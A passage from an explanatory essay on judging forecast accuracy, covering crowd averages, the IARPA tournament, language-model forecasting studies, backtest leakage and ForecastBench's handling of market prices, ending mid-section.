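Suppose four people forecast three events. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 90% | 30% | 0.170 |
| Ben | 90% | 30% | 90% | 0.170 |
| Cara | 30% | 90% | 90% | 0.170 |
| Dev | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.040 |
| Plain average | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0.076 |

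Ann, Ben and Cara each make one bad mistake, but on different events, so the other forecasts dilute it. The average beats all three of them and loses only to Dev. In general,

crowd's error = average member's error − variance of the members' forecasts

Here the average member's error is 0.1375 and the variance is 0.0619, which leaves an error of 0.0756 for the average forecast. The variance is never negative, so on the Brier score a plain average can't do worse than its members do on average. It isn't guaranteed to beat most of them, but it usually does when they make different mistakes. If all four had made the same mistake on the same event, averaging would not have reduced the error.

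A machine that scores 0.12 would beat three of the four people, and its maker could advertise an error 29% below that of the typical forecaster. But its skill against the plain average of the four people's forecasts is −59%, meaning its error is 59% higher.

Gardner and Tetlock discussed a game-theory model by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita that combines information from experts. They noted that a model that beats 80% of those experts may still lose to their average, because averages often beat 80% or more of the people in them. Collins reports that in Tetlock's data, the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average. Individual hedgehogs forecast poorly because they made extreme errors, but those errors were in opposite directions,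 so averaging helped hedgehogs more.

### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, made the plain average its official baseline. It did so because published research had found plain averages and ordinary prediction markets hard to beat, according to Matheny's planning presentation, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* (2010). In its formal call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), IARPA asked for methods that beat both, but set its yearly targets against the average alone.

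Each team would recruit its own forecasters and answer the same questions, about 100 a year, on subjects such as elections and debt defaults. The government would recruit a separate group and take the unweighted average of its forecasts. For yes-or-no events, the measure was the Brier score, averaged from the day a question opened until it expired. IARPA asked the teams to beat the government group's average by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth. These percentages are skill scores with the crowd average as the baseline.

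Five teams competed from 2011, including the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the project passed the 50% mark in its first year and every later one. *Forecasting Tournaments* reports that over the first two years and more than 200 questions, the project's best method beat the plain average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The 60% figure is a clean comparison because the project randomly assigned forecasters from the same pool of volunteers to the control group, where they worked alone and without training. The lead over the other teams is less informative because Tetlock thought some of them were badly managed.

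The paper gives no margin of error for either figure. It also reports that the method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, but that figure has the same weakness as Finley's percentage of correct forecasts.

Random assignment let the project measure what produced the gain:

- Recruiting and keeping better forecasters gave an advantage of roughly 10% over the other programs.
- An hour or so of training in probability and common biases added about 10%.
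- Working in teams or trading in a prediction market added about 10% over working alone.
- Weighting and adjusting the forecasts added 35% over a plain average.

If these gains multiply, the first three together cut the error by 27%, less than the statistics did alone.

The project's formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the result away from 50%, a step called extremizing. The reason is that people often know different things. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each learns a separate fact that justifies 70%. Each fact multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who knew all three would put the odds at (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. That is a probability of 93%, while the plain average of the three forecasts is still 70%. If all three had read the same article, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident. The size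 of the push therefore has to be estimated from past questions.

### Where superforecasters came from

At the end of each year, the project named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in elite teams. People who narrowly missed the cut-off were presumably almost as good. Some experts the project consulted expected the superforecasters to fall back toward the average, since the best 60 of 3,000 people will include many who were lucky.

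The superforecasters' performance didn't fall back in the second year, when five teams of 12 comfortably beat IARPA's fourth-year target. Luck can't explain a result that lasts into a new set of questions, but it is hard to say how much of it was talent, because the superforecasters also had better teammates and a flattering title that may have made them work harder. *Forecasting Tournaments* lists as an open question how they would have done without the title.

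Extremizing hardly improved the superforecasters' forecasts, because they already shared what they knew. It helped the ordinary crowd so much that Tetlock said the result almost matched the superforecasters in many cases. Anyone who has the individual forecasts and some past results can easily compute a better forecast than the plain average, so a new system that beats only the plain average may be no more accurate than a formula.

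### Teams, markets and weighted polls

In 2017 Pavel Atanasov and colleagues published an experiment from the tournament that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to polls, in which people stated probabilities. Over 261 events, the markets were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But the team polls were more accurate than the markets once the researchers weighted them by past accuracy and recency and then adjusted them for overcaution. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

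Atanasov and colleagues later compared prediction markets and team polls, using both small groups of elite forecasters and larger, less selective crowds. The elite groups beat the crowds in both systems, while markets and team polls were statistically tied. This suggests that choosing good forecasters matters more than choosing how to collect their forecasts.

Tetlock put the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market at 25% to 30%, and the columnist David Ignatius reported a similar lead for the project over a market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Neither market used real money, and economists objected that traders with nothing at stake make a weak market. Tetlock accepted that the tournament had not shown superforecasters regularly beating deep, liquid markets, which it never used as benchmarks.

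## Language models against a coin flip and the base rate

Forecasting tournaments produce yes-or-no questions in plain English, each with a deadline and a crowd forecast. The format suits language models, and researchers began entering them in 2023. The two best-known early studies compared the models with a fixed 50% forecast, the weakest baseline, and with the crowd consensus, one of the strongest. Neither used the base rate, which is usually between those two in strength.

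### GPT-4 without the news

In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. They used the tournament's 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether US car workers would strike and whether an Indian spacecraft would land a rover on the moon. They told GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster and consider base rates, gave it the background text from the site, and kept its first answer. For a fair comparison, they recorded the crowd's median forecast on the same day.

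GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a fixed 50% forecast and 0.07 for the crowd. The crowd's lead is too large to attribute to luck, but GPT-4's lead over the 50% forecast could be luck. With only 23 questions, the 95% range for that lead runs from about −0.03 to 0.13, so GPT-4 may have had no skill, or it may have halved the 50% forecast's error. On some questions, Schoenegger and Park showed GPT-4 the crowd's forecast, which did not clearly help.

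One handicap was that GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, while the people in the crowd could read that morning's news. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system to fix this. It worked in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes news searches for each.
2. A second model rates the articles for relevance and summarizes the best of them.
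3. Two versions of GPT-4 read the summaries and make three forecasts each. One version had extra training on earlier forecasts that had beaten the crowd.
4. The system averages the six forecasts, giving less weight to the extremes.

Halawi and colleagues tested their system on 914 questions from five forecasting sites and prediction markets, all opened after the models' training data ended. The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149 (lower is better), each with a standard error of 0.003. The best model without news scored 0.208. Most of the improvement came from the news. Removing the extra training raised the score only to 0.186, but removing the news search as well raised it to 0.206.

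The paper's abstract describes this as nearing the crowd and in some settings surpassing it. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024) objects that a deficit of 0.03 is hardly near, since the same paper calls a model's 0.02 improvement over a coin flip large. The system did better than the crowd only on questions the crowd found uncertain. Where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, for example, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240. A coin flip scores 0.25, so both were only slightly better than chance on those questions. The system did add a little information, since a weighted average of its forecast and the crowd's scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

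### Why a coin flip is too easy

Most forecasting questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date, and usually it doesn't. If a third of the questions resolve "yes", forecasting the base rate every time gets a Brier score of 0.222, while forecasting 50% every time gets 0.25. Any model that scores between the two is better than the coin flip but worse than the base rate.

Many early models scored in that range. When Halawi and colleagues asked 14 models for a bare probability without any news, ten scored below 0.25. Only four scored below 0.222, two versions of GPT-4 and two of Anthropic's Claude 2. If a third of the questions resolved "yes", anyone who knew the base rate would have scored better by always forecasting it than by using the other six. The full system scored 0.179, which beats the base rate as long as between 24% and 76% of the questions resolved "yes".

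A base rate calculated from the test questions uses hindsight, as Clayton objected in the case of Finley's tornado forecasts, but this makes little difference here. On the US prediction market Kalshi, 42% of a collection of 1,531 questions since 2021 resolved "yes", compared with 40% of a sample from late 2025. Forecasting 42% for every question in the later sample would have scored only 0.0004 worse than forecasting the true rate.

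### Two tests that include the base rate

That Kalshi sample comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025). Nel tested five leading models, without access to news, on 300 questions that resolved after October 1, 2025, the latest of their training cutoffs. Always predicting the base rate scores 0.24, and only Claude Opus 4.5 beat that. Nel concludes that most models do worse than uninformed guessing and that longer reasoning makes them more overconfident.

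The published counts suggest a simpler explanation for the worst scores. Nel asked the models for a "yes" or "no" answer, followed by the probability that the answer was "yes". A model that answers "no" should give a probability below 50%, so the last two columns of this table should nearly match.

| Model | Brier score | Skill over base rate | Times it answered "no" | Probabilities below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
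| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 6% | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | −41% | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | −44% | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | −45% | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 0.433 | −80% | 231 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%. It seems to have given the probability that its own answer was correct, rather than the probability of the event. If it answered "no, 90%" and the event did not happen, the scoring treated this as a 90% forecast of "yes" and gave a penalty of 0.81 instead of 0.01. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi appear to have sometimes made the same mistake.

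The yes-or-no answers are free of this problem. When GPT-5.2 answered "yes", the event happened 62% of the time, and when it answered "no", 34% of the time. Using those two percentages as its forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.226, which is 6% better than the base rate and practically the same as Claude's result. (As with Finley's forecasts, this is slightly generous.)

Claude's lead of 0.014 over the base rate could easily be luck too. With 300 questions, the paper's breakdown of Claude's forecasts by confidence level implies a standard error of about 0.014.

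In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no other information. Half the questions resolved by the end of 2024 and half from June 30, 2025 onward. In the later period, about 32% resolved "yes", and forecasting the base rate every time scored 0.216.

| Model | Training data ended | Score, earlier questions | Score, later questions | Skill over base rate, later questions |
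|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 | −8% |

The 95% ranges extend roughly 0.01 either side of each later score. All four Claude models therefore beat the base rate by more than chance would explain, the larger Qwen model is level with it, and the smaller one is worse. Newer Claude models did no better than older ones. Sonnet 4.6's score is harder to compare with the others because about a quarter of its answers were unusable.

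Li and colleagues call the later questions "post-cutoff", meaning that the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. According to the dates they list, that is true of the Qwen models and Opus 4.1 but not of the other three Claude models. This probably made little difference, because Opus 4.1 had the best score. Claude's training data also covered the events in the earlier questions, while Qwen's mostly did not, so if the Claude models had memorized the answers, their lead over Qwen should have been larger on those questions. But Opus 4.1's lead over the larger Qwen model was smaller on the earlier questions (0.020) than on the later ones (0.027).

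### How pooling creates false skill

Both studies compared each model with a single base rate for a set of questions about sport, elections, share prices and many other topics. Using one base rate for such varied questions can make a forecaster with no skill look impressive.

Suppose a question set has two equal groups, one in which 10% of questions resolve "yes" and one in which 90% do. A forecaster who knows only which group each question belongs to forecasts 10% for every question in the first group and 90% for every question in the second. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both groups. Half of all the questions resolve "yes", so always forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster therefore appears to have 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 64% skill against the pooled base rate, but has zero skill against each group's own base rate.

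In general,

pooled base rate's score = average score of the groups' own base rates + variance of those base rates

In the example, this is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. The variance is the false skill, and it grows as the groups differ more.

In *Measuring forecast skill*, the meteorologists Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two small islands where the weather is impossible to forecast. They simulated 40,000 days on each island and made every forecast a random draw from that island's usual weather. As they made one island warmer and the other colder, three standard skill scores rose from zero, although the forecasts never contained information about the next day. They also found that large differences between the islands make it hard to compare forecasters, since a mediocre one scores almost as well as a good one. Their remedy is to calculate the skill in each group against that group's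 own base rate and average the results.

For a mixed set of forecasting questions, the groups are kinds of question. Recognizing a question as the kind that usually resolves "no" is real knowledge, but anyone can get it from a list of past questions.

In Nel's study, the share of "yes" outcomes ranged from 13% for financial questions to 60% for questions about companies, leaving aside the smallest categories. Forecasting each category's own rate would give a Brier score of 0.224, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.227. This comparison favors the category rates, because they were calculated after the outcomes were known and some rest on fewer than ten questions. More than half of their improvement over the single base rate would appear by chance even if the categories didn't differ. Still, the study doesn't show that Claude, the only model in it with positive skill, forecasts better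 than category rates would.

The same doubt applies to part of the 11% to 15% that Li and colleagues report. Their subject labels may be too coarse to settle it, since half of the later questions are labelled "other". They found that three of the Claude models scored between 0.12 and 0.13 on weather questions and around 0.20 on sport, but this gap may not reflect greater skill at forecasting weather. If only 15% of the weather questions resolved "yes", forecasting 15% every time would score 0.128.

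Mixed sets also reward some kinds of skill more than others. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Someone who knows nothing about the rare events but is somewhat good at the 50% questions, scoring 0.15 on them, averages about 0.10. Ranking by average Brier score would put the second forecaster first, even if the rare events were more important, such as wars.

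### How answers leak into a backtest

Waiting for new outcomes takes months, so most studies of language models use backtests. The researcher picks a past date, finds questions that were open then and have since resolved, limits the model to information from before that date, and scores its forecasts immediately. Paleka and colleagues show how the outcome can leak into the backtest at each stage.

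A backtest can give away answers when the researcher chooses only questions that have already resolved. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher includes the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was "no". Likewise, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can only have resolved by 2024 if the answer was "yes". A forecaster that knows the date of the test can work out the answer without knowing anything about Sudan. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset and at least 10% in another dataset.

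Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event are a worse test of forecasting, because the question itself can reveal the answer. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. On one dataset of such questions, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the answers right.

News searches can also let in information from after the cutoff date. Search engines let users exclude pages dated after a given day, but websites update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January to September 2024. They got a page dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of results can also reveal later events.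 A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic showed the city's virology institute near the top, because the ranking reflected what people have looked for since then. Searches may also turn up the crowd's own forecast, though Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, found the market price or a figure close to it in only 8 of 1,024 news summaries.

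Finally, a model's training data may extend past the cutoff its developer states. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, and when asked about later events, the model responds that it has no knowledge of them. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting that month between the US and Chinese presidents. This isn't proof that the data extends past October, because newspapers that month had already discussed a possible meeting. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the events tested, or using only events after the model's release.

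If a system scores 0.20 on questions without leaks and answers a leaked 3.8% perfectly, its average falls to 0.192, an improvement of 4%. That is far too small to explain the Halawi system's lead over a coin flip, but it is enough to overturn a claim that a model has narrowly beaten the crowd. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that leakage changed any published conclusion. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested one possible source of leakage by collecting the news for 130 questions on the day they opened and for 334 others afterward. The models did about equally well on both sets.

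### The Center for AI Safety's "superhuman" forecaster

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, claimed that its forecasting system, FiveThirtyNine, beat human experts. The system combined GPT-4o with web search and an elaborate prompt, according to The Decoder's *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts*. The center's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* reports a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, in which the system gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 87.7% of cases and the crowd did so in 87.0%. According to FutureSearch, a thread announcing that AI could predict the future "at a superhuman level" had over half a million views within two days.

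On 177 questions, a difference of 0.7 percentage points is about one question. It is also a difference in the percentage of correct forecasts, the measure that misled Finley. On the Brier score, the review *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the system 0.0999 and the crowd 0.0952, so the system was 5% worse. It beat the crowd by 2%, scoring 0.0934, only after its developers rescaled its probabilities. FutureSearch suggests that a fair comparison would rescale the crowd's forecasts too. Tetlock's tournament team had found that rescaling can help a crowd a great deal.

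Danny Halawi then ran the published code on 324 new questions, all opened after November 2023. The online discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming* reproduces the results, which show an error of 0.195 for the system and 0.141 for the crowd. These questions were harder for both, but the system's error was now 38% larger than the crowd's. Halawi also found that the answer to one of the Metaculus questions had leaked. The developers had assumed that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023, but it had the answer to a question about Mike Johnson, who became speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month. This leak matters because the contest was decided by about one question.

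The critics had interests of their own, since Halawi had built a competing system and FutureSearch sells AI forecasting. FutureSearch also withdrew one of its accusations, that the developers had used an average of five random users' forecasts in place of the crowd's. But whatever the critics' motives, the developers called their system superhuman, and their claim that it had beaten the crowd did not hold up on new questions. Its score of 0.195 is still respectable, at 22% better than a coin flip and, if a third of the new questions resolved "yes", 12% better than the base rate.

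### Current models

Models have improved a good deal since then, especially when they can read the news. Lu gave 12 of them up to 30 news summaries for each of 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, did best, with a Brier score of 0.135, compared with 0.188 for GPT-4o. All but GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.274, beat a fixed forecast of 50%. Lu doesn't compare the scores with the base rate, but o3 would beat it if between 17% and 83% of the questions resolved "yes". If a third did, its skill would be 39%.

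Without news, the margin is much smaller. The best recent estimate is the 11% to 15% that Li and colleagues found for Claude models, and using a separate base rate for each kind of question would probably reduce it. However, few people who want a forecast would use a model without news. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes the current systems as leading models that their developers have modified specifically for forecasting. The base rate is now an easy test for such a system when it has access to the news, and the baselines worth beating are the crowd consensus and the market price.

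## ForecastBench and the market price shown to the forecaster

ForecastBench, a benchmark that the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024, compares AI systems with superforecasters and the market price. But the institute gives many entrants the market price along with the question, so an entrant can get a good score by copying the price.

### How the benchmark works

Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions about events that have not happened yet, which prevents most of the leaks that spoil backtests. Half are market questions, taken from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Metaculus and RAND collect forecasts instead of trades, so the "market price" of their questions is a crowd consensus. One market question asked whether US health officials would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. The other 250 are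 dataset questions, which software generates from data such as share prices, armed conflict records and economic statistics. An entrant's overall score is the simple average of its scores on the two kinds of question.

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025) describe two leaderboards. On the baseline leaderboard, language models answer without tools or the market price. On the tournament leaderboard, entrants may use web searches, extra training or several models at once. The institute also gives them the market price from the day it drew up the questions, usually ten days before the forecasts are due.

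Entrants join at different times, so they answer different questions of varying difficulty. To correct for this on market questions, the institute uses the squared error of the market price on the due date as the question's difficulty and subtracts it from the entrant's squared error. Suppose one entrant has a Brier score of 0.05 on questions where the market scored 0.04, and another has 0.12 where the market scored 0.14. The adjustment puts the second entrant ahead, despite its error being more than twice as large, because it did 0.02 better than the market and the first did 0.01 worse. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how all the entrants did on each question.

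The leaderboard then converts the result to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index. One who always forecasts 50% scores 50, because their Brier score is 0.25, whose square root is 0.5. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score and so gives forecasters an incentive to misreport their beliefs. That incentive nearly disappears over hundreds of independent questions.

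### The parity claim of July 2026

The institute has collected human forecasts for the benchmark only once, in July 2024. For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public to answer a sample of 200 questions, and scored each group's median forecast. The Brier score was 0.096 for the superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best language model. The most accurate models had all received the market price, and the best model without it scored 0.136.

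By October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 on the adjusted scale, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected the best model to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reads their reasoning and combines the forecasts. For each leading system, the institute calculated a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI,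 and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

None of those p-values shows a difference, but that does not establish a match, and the institute gives no margin within which it would treat two scores as equal. It does qualify its claim with "likely" in the title, and it warns in the post that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, that comparing them with newer systems depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time, and that the ranges for many systems overlap.

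The institute also reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and newer entries. Early leads there can disappear. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one still did by mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

### Good Judgment's objections

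Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' work to governments and businesses. These customers might prefer something cheaper if they believed AI was just as good. Eight days after the announcement, the company replied with *Not So Fast* (2026), which called the institute's claim on social media "clickbait".

Its main objection is that AI systems improve every month, while the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. The newest systems have not answered any of the questions the superforecasters answered, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. This makes the comparison less certain, but it doesn't obviously favor the AI systems. There is no clear reason why superforecasters would be better in 2026 than they were in 2024, except that they can now use AI too.

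Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the tournament had shown that teams do better. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues describe a nine-day exercise in which people first forecast individually and then, from about halfway through, could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. Still, each question got an average of eight forecasts, while Good Judgment says it normally assigns at least 16 people and lets them update as news arrives.

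A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum copy of *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of several superforecasters is unfair because a median usually beats most of the people who contribute to it. That was a good objection to the 2025 results, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which itself combines several models.

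The company's own evidence is thin. It says language models haven't equaled superforecasters in its client work, but it gives no figures and admits the sample is small. It also cited a large lead for professional forecasters over AI on Metaculus. That lead no longer holds, since Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a gap well within what chance could produce.

In November Good Judgment published a more useful comparison, *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). On the day before the election, superforecasters' probabilities for 16 races had a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters made these forecasts live, working in their usual way. But Iowa, Ohio and Michigan account for about three-quarters of the gap. In all three, the superforecasters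 gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. These results could reflect one correct judgment about the national mood rather than three separate successes.

A new human round would settle more than any of these arguments, and the institute announced one for fall 2026. On November 19, after talking with people at the institute, Alexander (2026) still cited the July announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as the evidence that AI equals top forecasters. No results from the new round had appeared by early December.

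### Copying the price

Good Judgment's main objection concerns the market price shown to the forecaster. The institute had already raised it when Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5 led the market questions in October 2025, although several newer models had entered. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices the institute had given it. It submitted exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price.

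A high correlation alone wouldn't prove copying, because two good forecasters of the same events will often agree. The exact matches are harder to explain without copying. The price in the prompt is ten days old and anyone with a web browser can look up the current one, so copying the old one isn't the best way to use a market price.

The institute has run its own standard models on identical questions with and without the market price, which shows how much the price helps. A pseudonymous analysis in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) puts the models' typical Brier Index on market questions at 51.5 without the price, barely above the score for always answering 50%, and at 68.1 with it. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs.

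The superforecasters also had the market price for all 90 market questions in their set, and some of them used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The comparison with AI is therefore fair in this respect, but neither side's score on these questions shows how well it would forecast a question that has no market.

### The price-copying score

To judge a score on the market questions, readers need to know what a forecaster would score by only copying the market price shown. Dominus worked this out from the institute's published code and data as they stood on August 11, 2026.

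The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the due date. Someone who submits that price therefore has the same error as the market on every question, and an adjusted score of exactly zero. Before converting to the index, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769. Copying the due-date price would therefore score

(1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3

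But the institute supplies an older price, which is less accurate. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767, a difference of 0.0076. The price-copying score is therefore

(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 = 70.9

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| The institute's standard models, without the price | 51.5 |
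| The institute's standard models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price supplied | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the tournament leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the market price supplied. Even the institute's own models, when given the price, usually scored worse than they would have by submitting it unchanged.

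The post is anonymous, but it agrees with what the institute has published. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty and that the supplied price is about ten days old. The superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, which means their Brier score was 0.0173 lower than the market's. Adding 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which converts to an index of 75.6, the figure on the leaderboard.

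The calculation also explains why the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August although they had made no new forecasts. The average difficulty that the institute adds back had risen by more than a third as harder questions resolved. Scores from different dates therefore can't be compared, and this applies to Good Judgment's April figures, which had the superforecasters leading by 80.3 to 75.8.

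### Testing 527 entries at once

A score above 72.3 could still be luck. For each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus resampled the entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its margin over the market varied. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better.

The adjusted scores compare the forecasters with the due-date price, although Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price they were shown. The due-date price is more accurate, so a few of the 442 may have matched the price they were given. It is still the right baseline for systems that can search the web, because they could look it up for free on the day they submitted their forecasts. Many of the 527 entries are runs of standard models with different prompts, so the count is a poor guide to how specialized systems do.

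The correction is necessary because, with enough forecasters, some will look good by chance. At the usual threshold, a forecaster exactly as accurate as the market has a 2.5% chance of appearing reliably better, so about 13 out of 527 such forecasters would appear better.

Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which keeps the share of false findings to no more than 5% on average. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. Every result up to the last one below its limit counts as a finding. The method is lenient when real effects are common. In the losing direction, the 442nd entry only needed a p-value below 442/527 × 0.05, or 0.042. In the winning direction, the smallest p-values were 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters, both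 above their limits of about 0.0001 and 0.0002.

With 2,000 samples, the smallest p-value Dominus could measure was 0.0005, so no forecaster, however good, could have passed alone. At least six would have had to reach that minimum for any of them to pass. The absence of winners is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. More samples would not have helped Cassi's system, though, because its p-value was about 40 times the limit.

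Dominus also tested Cassi's system and the superforecasters singly, without the correction, because other people had already named them. The institute had singled out Cassi's system in July, and Good Judgment had defended the superforecasters. A search through 527 entries inflates the chance of a lucky find, but a test of one forecaster chosen beforehand does not. In these single tests, both beat the market:

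| | Brier score below the market's by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 0.022 | 0.006 to 0.040 |
| Superforecasters | 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.035 |

The argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human standard before anyone had scored them. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute named because it had one of the best market scores among hundreds of entries. Dominus tested the system on largely the same data a few weeks later, so its lead over the market may be partly luck and needs to be confirmed on questions that resolved after July.

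An earlier test gives a reason for doubt. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy compared the leading entries with a method that uses no AI on 400 ForecastBench questions from the fall of 2025. The method submits the market price on market questions and the base rate for that kind of question on dataset questions. The table gives each system's lead over this method in Brier Index points.

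| System | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin Murphy's own system | +3.7 | +4.2 |
| Cassi | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Foresight | −0.2 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | −1.1 | +1.8 |
| Grok | −4.9 | +4.7 |

No outside system beat the market price by more than chance would explain. On dataset questions only GPT-5 and Grok reliably beat the base rate, and Cassi's system, then the top AI entry, did not. (Foresight and Grok answered only about half the questions, and Cassi has since improved its system.)

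Murphy's own system reliably beat both baselines, but it was tested in a backtest, while the others had forecast live. Murphy blocked later information in four ways and found that about 1.5% still got through. That leakage may be enough to matter, because the market price was already very accurate on these questions, with a Brier score of about 0.034. In a set of 200 market questions, knowing the outcome of three events that the market had given a 10% chance would produce nearly the whole gain.

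### Why margin over the price gives the same ranking

An obvious remedy for copying is to rank forecasters by how much they beat the price instead of by their Brier scores. It changes nothing. A forecaster's margin is

margin = market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

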